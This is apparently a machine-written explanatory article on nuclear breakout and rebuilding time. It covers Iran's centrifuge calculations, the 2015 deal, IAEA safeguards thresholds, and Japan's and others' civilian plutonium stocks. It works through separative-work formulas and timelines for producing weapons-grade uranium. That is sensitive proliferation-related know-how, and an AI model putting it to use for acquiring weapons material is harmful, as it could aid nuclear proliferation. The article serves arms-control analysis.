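# Estimating how fast a disarmed state with civilian nuclear infrastructure could rebuild nuclear weapons

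## What breakout time measures

Breakout time is an estimate of how long a state would need to make nuclear weapons once it had decided to. It usually covers only the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon. Governments and arms control analysts have mostly applied it to states that have never had nuclear weapons, above all Iran. For a state that built nuclear weapons, gave them up and kept running its power reactors and fuel plants, the more useful figure is rebuilding time, which is how long the state would need to have a stated number of usable warheads again.

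Published estimates of breakout time range from days to years, partly because countries differ. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (1996), the policy scholar Steve Fetter estimated that a developing country with little nuclear infrastructure would need five years or more, while an industrialized country with a stock of the right material could need as little as a few months. Estimates for the same country can also differ because some cover only the time to produce the material for a weapon, while others cover the time to produce the weapon itself. In March 2023, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Iran would need 10 to 15 days for the material and several months for an actual weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024).

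### Where the clock starts and stops

An estimate of breakout time needs a starting event, which may be the leaders' decision to rebuild, the first diversion of material from civilian use, the moment outsiders notice, or the state's formal withdrawal from a treaty. If a government decides to rebuild, prepares quietly for a year, withdraws from its treaty and has a weapon two months later, its breakout time is fourteen months measured from the decision but two months measured from the withdrawal. Estimates usually start from the decision, which is the event outsiders are least likely to see.

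End points vary even more. Breakout time is commonly defined as the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet by a former senior safeguards official. Other estimates include the time needed to build a working explosive device, a warhead that a missile can carry, or an arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) argues that estimates for one weapon are misleading because a single untested bomb is a poor deterrent. A government willing to run the risks of breakout would probably want several, which would take more material and time. Officials do not always make clear which end point they mean. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) complained that US intelligence officials liked to talk in timelines "while carefully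 obscuring their assumptions", and advised reporters to ask which event they meant.

Weaponization is the work of turning the material into a working weapon. It can overlap with obtaining the material, because much of the work on other components can proceed while the plants are still running. If M is the time to obtain the material and W is the weaponization time, the total lies between the longer of the two (everything in parallel) and M + W (nothing in parallel). When Iran and six world powers concluded their nuclear deal in 2015, US intelligence estimated W for Iran at a year, and the deal's limits kept M at about a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, the analysts assumed parallel work, so their total was about one year rather than two.

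People have long disagreed about how much W matters. In *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, an article from Barack Obama's presidency, Hymans and Gratias attributed to this disagreement the dispute between Obama and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over where to draw a red line for Iran. Netanyahu's position rested on the unstated assumption that having enough enriched uranium for a bomb was equivalent to having the bomb. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, holds that breakout does not accurately measure Iran's weapons capability.

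Analysts keep measuring fissile material because it is a bottleneck that outsiders can observe and count, according to Levite and Dalton (2026). A state also needs a warhead design, a means of delivery, trained forces and a plan for using them, all of which are harder to monitor. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* accepts the shortcut as understandable but warns that it can produce very misleading assessments. This measure leaves out a great deal for a state that has never built a weapon, but much less for one that has built thousands, at least for its first new warhead.

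### The material and the plants that make it

Fissile material can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice, it means certain forms of uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% U-235, the isotope that fuels the explosion. Enrichment raises that share, now mostly with gas centrifuges. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) gives the usual ranges: about 3 to 5% for power-plant fuel, above 20% for highly enriched uranium (HEU), and at least 90% for what people normally mean by weapons-grade. The same equipment can produce all three, which is why breakout estimates include plants built to make reactor fuel.

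Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It builds up in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the used fuel. Some countries separate plutonium to make new reactor fuel, but it could also go into a pit, the fissile core of a modern warhead.

Civilian plants that handle such material in states without nuclear weapons operate under safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses these accounting measures, seals, cameras and inspections to check that nobody has diverted civilian material to weapons. Safeguards are meant to reveal diversion and to deter it through the risk of getting caught, but they do not physically stop it.

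### Significant quantities and detection goals

Inspectors need to know how much missing material is too much and how soon they must detect the loss. They measure the amount against the significant quantity, which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium (about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium). These planning figures are for a first weapon and allow for processing losses. An experienced state could build a weapon with less.

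Fetter reports three goals for detection time, each with a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity. The goals are based on what the agency calls conversion time, the time needed to turn a given form of material into finished metal components of a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal, from Fetter | Conversion time, from the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg U-235 | one month | 7–10 days |
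| Plutonium or HEU, unirradiated compounds and mixtures | same | one month | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | same | three months | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg U-235 | one year | 3–12 months |

The significant quantities for plutonium and HEU have not changed since Fetter wrote, and each of the three goals is still equal to or slightly longer than the longest conversion time in its range. But the agency's current definition of detection time is an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward weapons material, with no set number of months, and the agency sets its performance targets state by state. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an earlier edition, which matched detection time roughly to conversion time but allowed longer in states where the agency had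 found no sign of undeclared activity.

Conversion times are short because the agency assumes that every necessary facility already exists, that the state has tested its processes and that all the non-nuclear parts are ready. It also leaves out transport and final assembly. Few states that have never had nuclear weapons would be nearly that prepared, but a former nuclear power might be. In the table, metal takes 7 to 10 days to convert and the goal for detecting its loss is a month, so inspectors could meet that goal and still discover the loss weeks after such a state had finished the components.

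Fetter wanted both standards tightened before any general disarmament. He would lower the significant quantity, because the nuclear powers know how to build weapons with far less material, and shorten the one-month goal to perhaps a week. He doubted that inspectors could meet the tighter standards at large reprocessing plants with a reasonable amount of effort, and he thought even the existing ones would strain the technology there.

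### Breakout time minus detection delay

Other governments care about breakout time because it limits how long they have to respond to a violation. They cannot respond until they learn of it, so the useful warning time is B − D, where B is the breakout time and D is the detection delay (the time between the start of the violation and its discovery). A response that takes time R to organize works only if R is less than B − D.

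The think tank CNAS built this comparison into its definition of a "breakout capability", the point at which Iran could produce material so quickly or so secretly that the world could not detect it and respond in time. Limits on plants and stocks help by lengthening B, and better inspection helps by shortening D. The one-year target in the Iran talks was a judgement about R, meant to leave enough time for an international response, according to Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official cited by the Congressional Research Service. By May 2022 breakout time had fallen to weeks. Robert Malley, the US envoy for Iran, told the Senate in testimony reproduced by The Iran Primer that Iran could potentially make a bomb's worth of material "before we can know it, let alone stop it", meaning that B − D had dropped to zero or below.

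Detection time depends heavily on whether the state works openly or in secret. Gary Samore of Brandeis University distinguishes a breakout, in which a state races ahead at its declared plants, from a "sneak out", in which it works in secret. Inspectors are already present at declared plants, and a Washington Institute fact sheet puts detection of an unconcealed violation in Iran at two weeks in the worst case, with another week or two before the IAEA's governing board could take formal action. If the state hides its work, environmental samples become the main evidence, and the results alone take at least two months.

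A longer breakout time is not always safer, because the time left to respond depends on when the effort is detected. If inspectors notice a six-month dash after two weeks, other states have five and a half months to respond. A covert effort might need two years, but if nobody notices it for 23 months, they have only one month. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government has long judged Iran more likely to use covert plants than declared ones, but the best-known breakout figures all describe declared plants.

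The time needed to investigate early evidence must also be subtracted from B − D. Such evidence is seldom certain, and Fetter feared that in a disarmed world, governments expecting a rival to break out might react hastily to signs that later proved false. He wanted inspectors to have time to investigate fully before anyone responded.

### What is different about a state that has disarmed

A state that once had an arsenal has already done most of the work that W measures, because it has proven designs, people who have built warheads and perhaps some of the tooling. Fetter estimated that designing and fabricating the bomb might take a former nuclear-weapon state as little as one month, compared with up to a year for other industrialized countries, and that most of this work could overlap with getting the material. The time to a first weapon therefore depends almost entirely on M, which depends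 on the material the civilian nuclear industry still holds and the facilities it still runs. Fetter puts M at zero for a state with separated plutonium or HEU in store, and at one to two years for a state with no nuclear facilities.

The civilian industry affects D too. Legal work with nuclear material makes illegal work harder to detect, but Fetter expected a rebuilding programme to involve several hundred scientists and technicians, any of whom might reveal it. Hiding a few old bombs would take only a handful of people. A state that did this would never have fully disarmed, so rebuilding time would be irrelevant. Inspectors could not rule this out for a state that once had a large arsenal, because Fetter put the uncertainty in past production at several percent or more, perhaps enough for hundreds of warheads. Estimates of rebuilding time therefore assume that the state's declarations were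 honest when it made them.

Schemes designed for states that have never built nuclear weapons fit a disarmed state badly. Levite and Dalton place states on a single scale that runs from latency (general technical capacity, no weapons plan, more than two years away) through deliberate hedging to a "threshold" three to six months from a first device, and then to weapons that are hours from use. The scale combines capability with intent, but a state can have the capability without the intent. Levite and Dalton observe that Japan, with little sign of any plan for weapons, could probably have them within months. A disarmed state that kept its reprocessing plants would be in the same position, with the advantage of having built weapons before.

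Whether disarmament can be permanent at all is the question that Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, took up for VERTIC, a London research centre on treaty verification. In the dictionary sense they thought it could not, since knowledge survives and any state with enough will and resources can rearm. They proposed to treat irreversibility as a scale of how costly and difficult the reversal would be. At the low end a state has dismantled its warheads and left the rest alone, so that its factories could simply put them back together or make more. At the high end it has abandoned its nuclear infrastructure altogether. In between, a state's place depends on how much weapons-usable material it has as intact pits and how much in other forms, on its ability to make more material and shape it into pits, and on whether it still has assembly plants and delivery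 systems. (The study works this through for three invented countries.)

Civilian plants shorten breakout time even under perfect inspection. Cliff and colleagues distinguish verification from irreversibility. Inspectors can discover that a state has begun to rearm, and the fear of discovery may deter it, but inspection by itself cannot prevent rearmament. Removing the enrichment plant does slow it. The order of the disarmament steps matters too. Cliff and colleagues imagine a state that gives up its last warhead and changes its mind a year later. It can rearm promptly if it left its stocks and plants for last, since a year is probably too short to have got rid of them, but not if it ran them down years earlier.

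They also thought a state able to estimate how long it would take to rebuild a given number of weapons would gain some predictability, which could steady its relations with other states.

Their idea is now largely accepted among specialists, according to *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025). The paper also reports that neither governments nor experts have agreed on a definition, and that some doubt the search for one is worth the effort. Mayhew and colleagues describe a 2018 paper from an international partnership on disarmament verification that added two criteria to cost and difficulty: the time reconstitution would take, and the likelihood that others would detect it. Time matters separately from cost because a rich state in an emergency can spend its way through obstacles that would delay a poor one for years.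 The Manhattan Project began with no nuclear industry and, at enormous expense, produced two kinds of bomb in under three years.

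## Calculating the time from enrichment capacity

For a state that would enrich its own uranium, analysts calculate M (the time to obtain the material) by dividing the enrichment work that one weapon's worth of uranium requires by the work the state's centrifuges do in a year. Most public breakout figures for Iran rest on some version of this calculation. People outside government can do it too, because it needs few inputs and the IAEA's inspection reports supply most of them.

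### Separative work

Enrichment splits uranium into two streams. The product has a larger share of U-235 than the original feed, and the tails have a smaller one. The effort depends on how much uranium goes through the plant and how far apart the two streams end up. Engineers measure it in separative work units (SWU). A handout for a university course, MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), gives the standard formula. With T for the tails, it is:

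S = P·V(xP) + T·V(xT) − F·V(xF), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

S is the separative work in SWU. P, T and F are the masses of uranium in the product, tails and feed, in kilograms, and xP, xT and xF are the shares of U-235 in each, written as fractions. The value function V assigns a number to each kilogram of uranium based only on its share of U-235. V is zero when that share is one half and grows as the share moves toward 0 or 1. The separative work is the total value of the product and tails minus the total value of the feed.

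Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the mass of the feed (F) equals the mass of the product (P) plus the mass of the tails (T), or F = P + T. The same holds for the U-235 alone, so F·xF = P·xP + T·xT, where each x is the share of U-235 in that material. Once an analyst has chosen the amount of product and the three shares, these equations give the amounts of feed and tails. For fixed shares, the separative work is proportional to the amount of product.

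In MIT's example, a kilogram of reactor fuel at 3% U-235 takes 5.5 kg of natural uranium and a little over 4 SWU. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* used a spreadsheet built by the physicist Richard Garwin to get about 170 SWU for a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium at 90%, starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.4% U-235 in the tails. At that rate, the 27 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity takes about 4,600 SWU. Published figures for one weapon range from 4,000 to 6,000 SWU, depending mainly on how much uranium the analyst allows for the weapon and how much U-235 is left in the tails.

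### From machines to months

If N is the number of centrifuges and u is the work each one does in a year, then M = S / (N × u), in years. Olli Heinonen, the former IAEA safeguards chief, did this calculation for Iran in his March 2015 Washington Institute fact sheet. Enriching enough natural uranium for one weapon takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran was running about 9,000 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges, which had averaged between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year each. At 1 SWU, enrichment would take 5,000 / 9,000 = 0.56 years, or six to seven months. At 0.95 SWU it would take seven months, and at 0.75 SWU nearly nine.

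The Wisconsin Project, a US group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, calculated the time for the same machines in autumn 2015 and got 6.8 months. The agreement with Heinonen's estimate is partly luck. The Wisconsin Project allowed less uranium for each weapon, so its estimate required only 4,000 SWU, but it also assumed that each machine produced 0.79 SWU a year. Both figures are about a fifth lower than Heinonen's, so the differences cancel out when one is divided by the other. Combining the Wisconsin Project's 4,000 SWU with Heinonen's 1 SWU per machine would give 5.3 months, and the opposite pairing would give 8.4.

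A state that already has partly enriched uranium can start from there, and this shortens the time a great deal. Garwin's spreadsheet shows by how much, with the tails held at 0.4%:

| Starting material | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711% U-235) | 170 | none |
| Reactor-grade (3.67%) | 63 | 63% |
| Research-reactor fuel (19.75%) | 18 | 90% |

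Enriching uranium to 20% takes nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%, because enrichment consists mostly of removing uranium that isn't U-235. In natural uranium, each kilogram of U-235 comes with about 140 kg of the rest. At 3.67% it comes with 26 kg, and at 20% with only 4 kg, so little remains to remove. FPRI, a foreign policy institute in Philadelphia, calls low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work," a phrase it borrowed from the Princeton physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser.

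For the same 9,000 machines, the Washington Institute fact sheet puts the time at three months from Iran's stock of 3.5% uranium, about half as long as from natural uranium. The Wisconsin Project's estimate is nearly the same for natural uranium but only 1.6 months for the enriched stock, because it assumes that a state with plenty of stock would be willing to waste more uranium to reduce the enrichment work.

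Under its November 2013 interim agreement with the six powers, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20% and diluted or converted the roughly 200 kg it had, while about 9,000 centrifuges kept running at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank led by the physicist David Albright, estimated that this lengthened breakout time from between 1.0 and 1.6 months to about two months (Albright and Burkhard 2020, *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*).

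### How the 2015 deal reached one year

The negotiators of the 2015 deal used the same division in reverse, starting with a time and looking for limits that would produce it. The Obama administration wanted at least one year. Albright and Stricker write in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon* that few international responses, even military ones, take less than six to twelve months to organize, and that such a period implies a maximum number of centrifuges. If a weapon takes 5,000 SWU and a machine does 1 SWU a year, a one-year breakout time allows about 5,000 machines.

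Under the April 2015 framework, set out in the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Iran would reduce its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all of them IR-1s, and only 5,060 of those would enrich uranium. It would also cut its low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. The White House put the existing breakout time at two to three months and said the limits would extend it to at least a year for at least ten years.

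Figures from the Wisconsin Project show why the deal needed both limits.

| IR-1 centrifuges in use | From natural uranium | From low-enriched stock |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 6.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 6,104 (installed under the deal) | 10 months | 2.4 months |
| 5,060 (enriching under the deal) | 12 months | 2.9 months |

If only its machines had been limited, Iran could have used its existing stock and finished in about three months. With a limit only on stock, its 9,000 running machines would have needed less than seven months. The right-hand column assumes the state has at least a full weapon's worth of low-enriched uranium, a little over 1,000 kg. The permitted 300 kg was less than a third of that, so Iran would have had to make most of its material from natural uranium.

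A stock limit would fail sooner than a tight limit on centrifuges if a state stopped cooperating. FPRI pointed out in February 2015 that a stock limit works only while the state keeps giving up what its plants produce. Iran could shorten its breakout time just by no longer shipping material out. Under a tight limit on centrifuges, it would have to install new machines, which inspectors would notice.

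In *Coming Up Short* (2026), Sharp, who co-wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article on the Iran talks, uses a small model that comes closer to what a breakout under the deal would have involved. The model starts with a capacity of 5,000 SWU per year and a 300 kg stockpile, then adds about 340 centrifuges each month as Iran takes old ones out of storage. Processing takes about nine months. Sharp allows extra time for set-up, "with some hand-waving", which brings the total closer to a year.

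### Why estimators disagreed

Between 2013 and 2015, published estimates for Iran ranged from about one month to eighteen months. The estimators agreed on the physics and mostly on the inspection data, but disagreed about which machines and stocks to count and how well the machines would work.

The eighteen months came from a study on an Iranian website, apparently with some official backing, which gave that figure as the minimum for the material alone. Albright and Stricker checked its inputs and got two to three months. The study had raised the work for one weapon from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU to allow for inefficiency, but its figure for the output of each centrifuge already did so. Correcting this reduced its range from 12 to 18 months to 6.7 to 10.5. The study had also started from natural uranium, although Iran held enough low-enriched uranium for several weapons. Starting from that stock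 cut the time to about a third, or 2.2 to 3.5 months. The study had also left out 9,000 idle centrifuges, counting only the 9,000 that were enriching in the same plants. Including the idle machines halved the remaining time, to between 1.1 and 1.8 months. Albright and Stricker then added some weeks for set-up.

Each of these corrections is at most a factor of three, but multiplied together they come to ten. Counting the inefficiency twice was a mistake that any reader could check, while whether to count idle machines is a judgement about what a government in a hurry would do and how soon it could get them running. The study also put set-up at six months or more, which Albright and Stricker thought far too long. It then added the time to build later facilities to the enrichment time, although a state would probably build them while the centrifuges were running.

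The eighteen-month figure suited a government that wanted to keep its centrifuges. Albright's institute also had a preferred outcome for the talks, which was fewer centrifuges. But its corrected range is close to the two months that John Kerry, then US secretary of state, had given the Senate.

In the summer of 2015, Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, argued in the *New York Times* that the real breakout time under the deal was three months. His later account of the calculation, the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, accepts that the official assumptions lead to about a year, then changes three of them. He halved the amount of uranium assumed necessary for a weapon, which cut the estimate from twelve months to six. Assuming that Iran could keep some of its uranium enriched to 20% cut it to four months, and assuming that it could bring stored centrifuges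 back into use cut it to three.

Graham Allison and Gary Samore of Harvard's Belfer Center had already answered the op-ed in *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*. They replied that an expert might manage with less uranium than the IAEA's figure, but that a country building its first bomb would want more. In Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, a former US official who had worked on the 2013 agreement called the lower figure Kuperman's best argument, but also expected Iran to prefer certainty on its first attempt. This defence of the IAEA's figure works for Iran but not for a state that had built and tested thousands of warheads, for which Kuperman's lower figure is the better assumption.

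Their disagreement over the 20% uranium was about the deal's terms. Both sides accepted that Iran could convert solid uranium back into the gas that centrifuges use in only weeks. Allison and Samore said the deal would require Iran to dilute the material or ship it abroad, while Kuperman doubted that Iran would agree. According to Albright and Burkhard, Iran's stock was down to 300 kg, none of it enriched above 3.67%, when the limits took effect in January 2016. Allison and Samore were largely right on this point, although a Belfer Center policy brief noted that some excess low-enriched uranium remained in the country.

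The deal put about 13,000 centrifuges into monitored storage instead of destroying them, and estimates of how quickly Iran could reinstall them varied. Allison and Samore thought that it would take weeks or months and that inspectors would notice at once. The Brookings commentary noted that Iran had installed about 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the following year, so two years of rapid expansion had added fewer than 13,000. Iran's atomic energy chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that the country could reinstall everything within 45 days, and the Belfer Center brief found this plausible. The brief estimated four to five months, starting from natural uranium, with 9,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m machines back in place.

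Kuperman and Brookings disagreed about what the official estimate assumed. Kuperman believed that it left out Iran's stored centrifuges, while Brookings said that the time needed to install them was a significant part of it. Albright and Burkhard later resolved most of this disagreement. The US Department of Energy had assumed that Iran would reinstall its IR-1s but not its thousand IR-2ms. Albright and Burkhard's calculator gives a breakout time of 12.4 months under that assumption, and seven or eight months if Iran also reinstalls the IR-2ms. Senior officials had privately confirmed the assumption to one of the two analysts, but proponents of the deal did not welcome public discussion of it. The Tower reported that Albright had told the Senate in August 2015 that breakout could take as little as six to seven months.

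A thousand machines matter this much because each IR-2m has the enrichment capacity of several IR-1s. Albright and Burkhard put that capacity at about 3.6 SWU a year, so a thousand IR-2ms would have added 3,600 SWU a year to the roughly 5,000 that the deal left running. The simple division then gives seven months (5,000 / 8,600 of a year). Heinonen and Henderson (2015) argued for the same reason in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does not Shrink* that one had to know the machines' efficiency as well as their number.

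Even the output of the IR-1 was uncertain. Inspectors could measure how much enriched uranium a plant had produced, but to get the output per machine they had to divide by the number of machines running, which they knew for certain only on the days they visited. The Wisconsin Project adds that Iran might have held production down on purpose. Brookings thought this unlikely, at least on a large scale, because Iran had wanted to build up a big stock quickly, and it accepted an estimate of 1 SWU per machine per year. The Arms Control Association says the US government reportedly had its own IR-1s to test. Lowering the estimate from 1 SWU to 0.75 increases the calculated time for the 5,060 permitted machines from twelve months to sixteen.

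Estimators also had different purposes. Albright and Burkhard call their figure a "realistic minimum" and say it is not an average or a best guess. It allows for breakage and other routine losses, but not for every delay that Iran's programme had suffered. A government planning a response has good reason to want such a minimum, but anyone who reads it as a forecast will expect a bomb too soon.

They also warn that simple division gives times that are too short for a small and inefficient programme like Iran's, so they lengthen their results based on computer simulations. The effect may be large. The Washington Institute fact sheet gives seven to eight months for 6,500 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium, while FPRI reports that Albright's institute calculated a year for 6,000 machines and the same stock. The smaller number of machines explains less than a month of that gap, and different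 allowances for losses probably explain much of the rest.

Estimates that count only existing machines also leave out how fast a state can add new ones. Sharp applied the same model to a 2026 proposal that would leave Iran with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium. The result was only six to seven months, because Iran had since shown that it could install much better machines about three times as fast. This assumes that Iran has the machines on hand or can make them quickly, and Sharp acknowledges that no outsider knows whether it does or can. A disarmed state that had dismantled its enrichment plants but kept its centrifuge factories would pose the same problem.

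### A commercial plant

Enriching uranium for a weapon takes far less work than enriching a year's fuel for a large reactor, because the fuel weighs about 21 tonnes and a weapon needs only some tens of kilograms. A year's fuel takes about 100,000 SWU, and the Wisconsin Project calculated that Iran's 9,000 running centrifuges would have needed more than ten years to produce it. By the same group's figures, a plant just large enough to fuel one reactor could make material for about 25 weapons a year.

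A large industrial state might have a plant with a capacity of 5 million SWU a year, enough for about fifty such reactors. At 5,000 SWU per weapon, the plant could enrich enough natural uranium for one weapon in 5,000 / 5,000,000 = 0.001 years, or just under nine hours. Starting from reactor-grade uranium at 3.67%, it would take a little over three hours. The arguments of 2015 hardly matter at this scale, since the time from natural uranium is seven hours if a weapon takes 4,000 SWU and ten and a half if it takes 6,000. Enriching enough natural uranium for a thousand weapons would take one year.

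No state could have the material nine hours after deciding to make it. A commercial plant produces uranium enriched to only a few per cent, and the division leaves out the time needed to change what the plant makes. Albright and Stricker estimated that the changeover at Iran's much smaller plants would take weeks, not months, and said that preparation could shorten it. Their estimate may not apply to a plant hundreds of times larger, but even a few days would be many times longer than nine hours.

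*Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Glaser, Goldston and Walker, 2016) gives a more careful figure for a plant of 4 million SWU a year in which the operator converts only one unit, an eighth of the total. After the changeover, and with ten days' worth of earlier production as feed, that unit could make 17 significant quantities a month, or one about every two days. Inspectors could meet the one-month detection goal for highly enriched uranium and still discover the conversion only after the unit had made enough for 17 weapons.

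With M this short, the useful warning time B − D depends on how quickly inspectors notice the change at the plant. Glaser and colleagues think unattended instruments could detect it quickly. But Goldston (2025), in *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?*, calls it very difficult to verify that enrichment is exclusively peaceful.

The calculation also stops at enriched uranium gas. Converting the gas to metal and building the weapon would take Iran several months or longer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. Even the one month that Fetter allowed a former nuclear power is about eighty times the calculated nine hours. For a large state that has disarmed but kept its commercial enrichment plants, the time to a first new weapon therefore depends on set-up and weaponization, and adding or removing a few thousand centrifuges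 would make almost no difference.

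## Counting civilian plutonium and highly enriched uranium

For a state that already holds separated plutonium or HEU, M (the time to obtain the material) is close to zero. How soon it could have a weapon then depends on whether the government can get at the material, how long its technicians need to turn it into metal components, and how long the rest of the weapon takes. Analysts start by counting what is in store. This is easier than working out the output of centrifuges, because in the late 1990s nine countries agreed to declare their civilian plutonium to the IAEA every year. (China stopped after its declaration for 2016.)

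### The declared stocks

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms control specialists, collects the declarations. According to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), declared stocks of separated plutonium totaled about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, about 5 tonnes more than a year earlier. Five countries held nearly all of it.

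| Country | Held there (tonnes) | Owned by that country (tonnes) | Significant quantities held there |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 140.9 | 116.8 | 17,600 |
| France | 113.7 | 99.3 | 14,200 |
| Russia | 66.1 | 66.1 | 8,300 |
| United States | 49.4 | 49.4 | 6,200 |
| Japan | 8.6 | 44.4 | 1,100 |

The last column divides each stock by 8 kg, the significant quantity for plutonium. Japan has since published a figure of 9,911 kg for the end of 2025, or about 1,240 significant quantities. In *Policy and Technical Issues Facing a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, Mian and von Hippel assume an average of 4 kg for American and Russian warheads, which would double every number in the column. The choice between 4 kg and 8 kg does not affect the time to a first weapon, since one weapon needs only a tiny part of any of these stocks.

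The plutonium counted as civilian differs greatly between countries. IPFM believes that most of the American stock of 49.4 tonnes is still inside weapon components from surplus warheads. Most of the British, French and Japanese plutonium came from power-reactor fuel.

The world had about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, of which about 140 tonnes was in weapons or available for them, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). If every nuclear power destroyed all the plutonium it keeps for weapons, about three-quarters of the world's stock would remain. Most HEU, by contrast, was in weapons or available for them (about 1,100 of 1,240 tonnes).

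States without nuclear weapons hold only about 4 tonnes of unirradiated HEU in total. France declares 5.4 tonnes of civilian HEU, 3.7 of them unirradiated, and Britain declares 0.6 tonnes, 0.5 of them unirradiated. It is harder to estimate how many weapons a tonne of HEU could make than a tonne of plutonium, because the significant quantity counts only the U-235, and HEU can be anything from 20% U-235 upward. France's unirradiated stock would be about 135 significant quantities if it were all enriched to 90%, but only 30 at 20%, and material at the low end would need more enrichment before use in weapons.

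### Japan's plutonium

Japan is the usual test case because no other state without nuclear weapons has built as large a plutonium industry. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists a total of 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, of which only 9.9 tonnes was in Japan. Britain held 21.7 tonnes and France 12.8, left there after they reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract. A Japanese government that had decided to build weapons could hardly expect either country to return the plutonium, so the relevant stock is the roughly 1,240 significant quantities in Japan rather than the total of 5,550.

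Most of the plutonium in Japan is in mixed oxide (MOX), a blend of uranium and plutonium, as powder or finished reactor fuel rather than metal. The IAEA's conversion time for MOX is one to three weeks.

Japan's domestic plutonium stock grew by 1.3 tonnes in 2025, although the country separated no plutonium that year. The increase was in MOX fuel made in France for the Takahama power station. An estimate based only on the output of Japan's own plants would have missed this increase, which came to 160 significant quantities. Japan's declared policy is to reduce its stock. In June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all the country's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use.

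The domestic stock could grow much faster if Japan finished its large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Honshu. The original completion date was 1997. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), the date has since moved 27 times and is now the end of March 2027. The prefecture's governor has said the plant will "definitely be delayed" again, while the national government insists that the deadline holds. nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reported that the plant was still unfinished in September 2026.

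The operator of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant expects to separate the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028 and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030, according to IPFM's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). That would be 400 significant quantities a year. At full design capacity the plant would separate 6.6 tonnes a year, according to Japanese power company figures cited in Takubo and von Hippel's *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023). The factory that is meant to turn this plutonium into fuel will not produce any before fiscal 2030, so the plutonium would accumulate for a couple of years. This would not bring a first Japanese weapon much closer, because M is already near zero, but it would raise the number of weapons that Japan could build afterwards.

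### Six months or five years

Estimates for Japan range from six months to five years, even though M is near zero. The Washington Times (2025) still reported that range in December 2025.

The six-month figure has been around for half a century, and nobody seems to have calculated it. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, tried to trace its origin in *How Long For Japan To Build A Deterrent?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006). Many writers had repeated it, but only Ariel Levite offered evidence, a 1994 *Sunday Times* story about a British government report, which credited Japan with the parts and expertise for a bomb but did not say how long building one would take. Lewis traced a more exact-sounding version, 183 days, to a 1995 Japanese magazine article that none of the people quoting it appeared to have seen. He then found an older source, described in *N Minus Six Months* (Arms Control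 Wonk, 2007). An unnamed "strategic thinker" had told the journalist Richard Halloran in 1976 that Japan was "N minus six months", a claim Lewis thought plainly false.

The longer figure comes from the conservative newspaper *Sankei Shimbun*, which in December 2006 described an internal government study completed that September. AFP's *Japan Needs Three To Five Years To Build Nukes* (2006) gives the main findings as three to five years, 200 to 300 billion yen (then $1.7 to 2.5 billion) and hundreds of engineers. The study has never been published, and the government denied that it existed, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How long would it take Japan?* (2006). The newspaper certainly reported three to five years, but what the officials wrote is unconfirmed. A 1967 US intelligence estimate, which Lewis cites, also gave Japan three to five years to develop a nuclear warhead for a ballistic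 missile.

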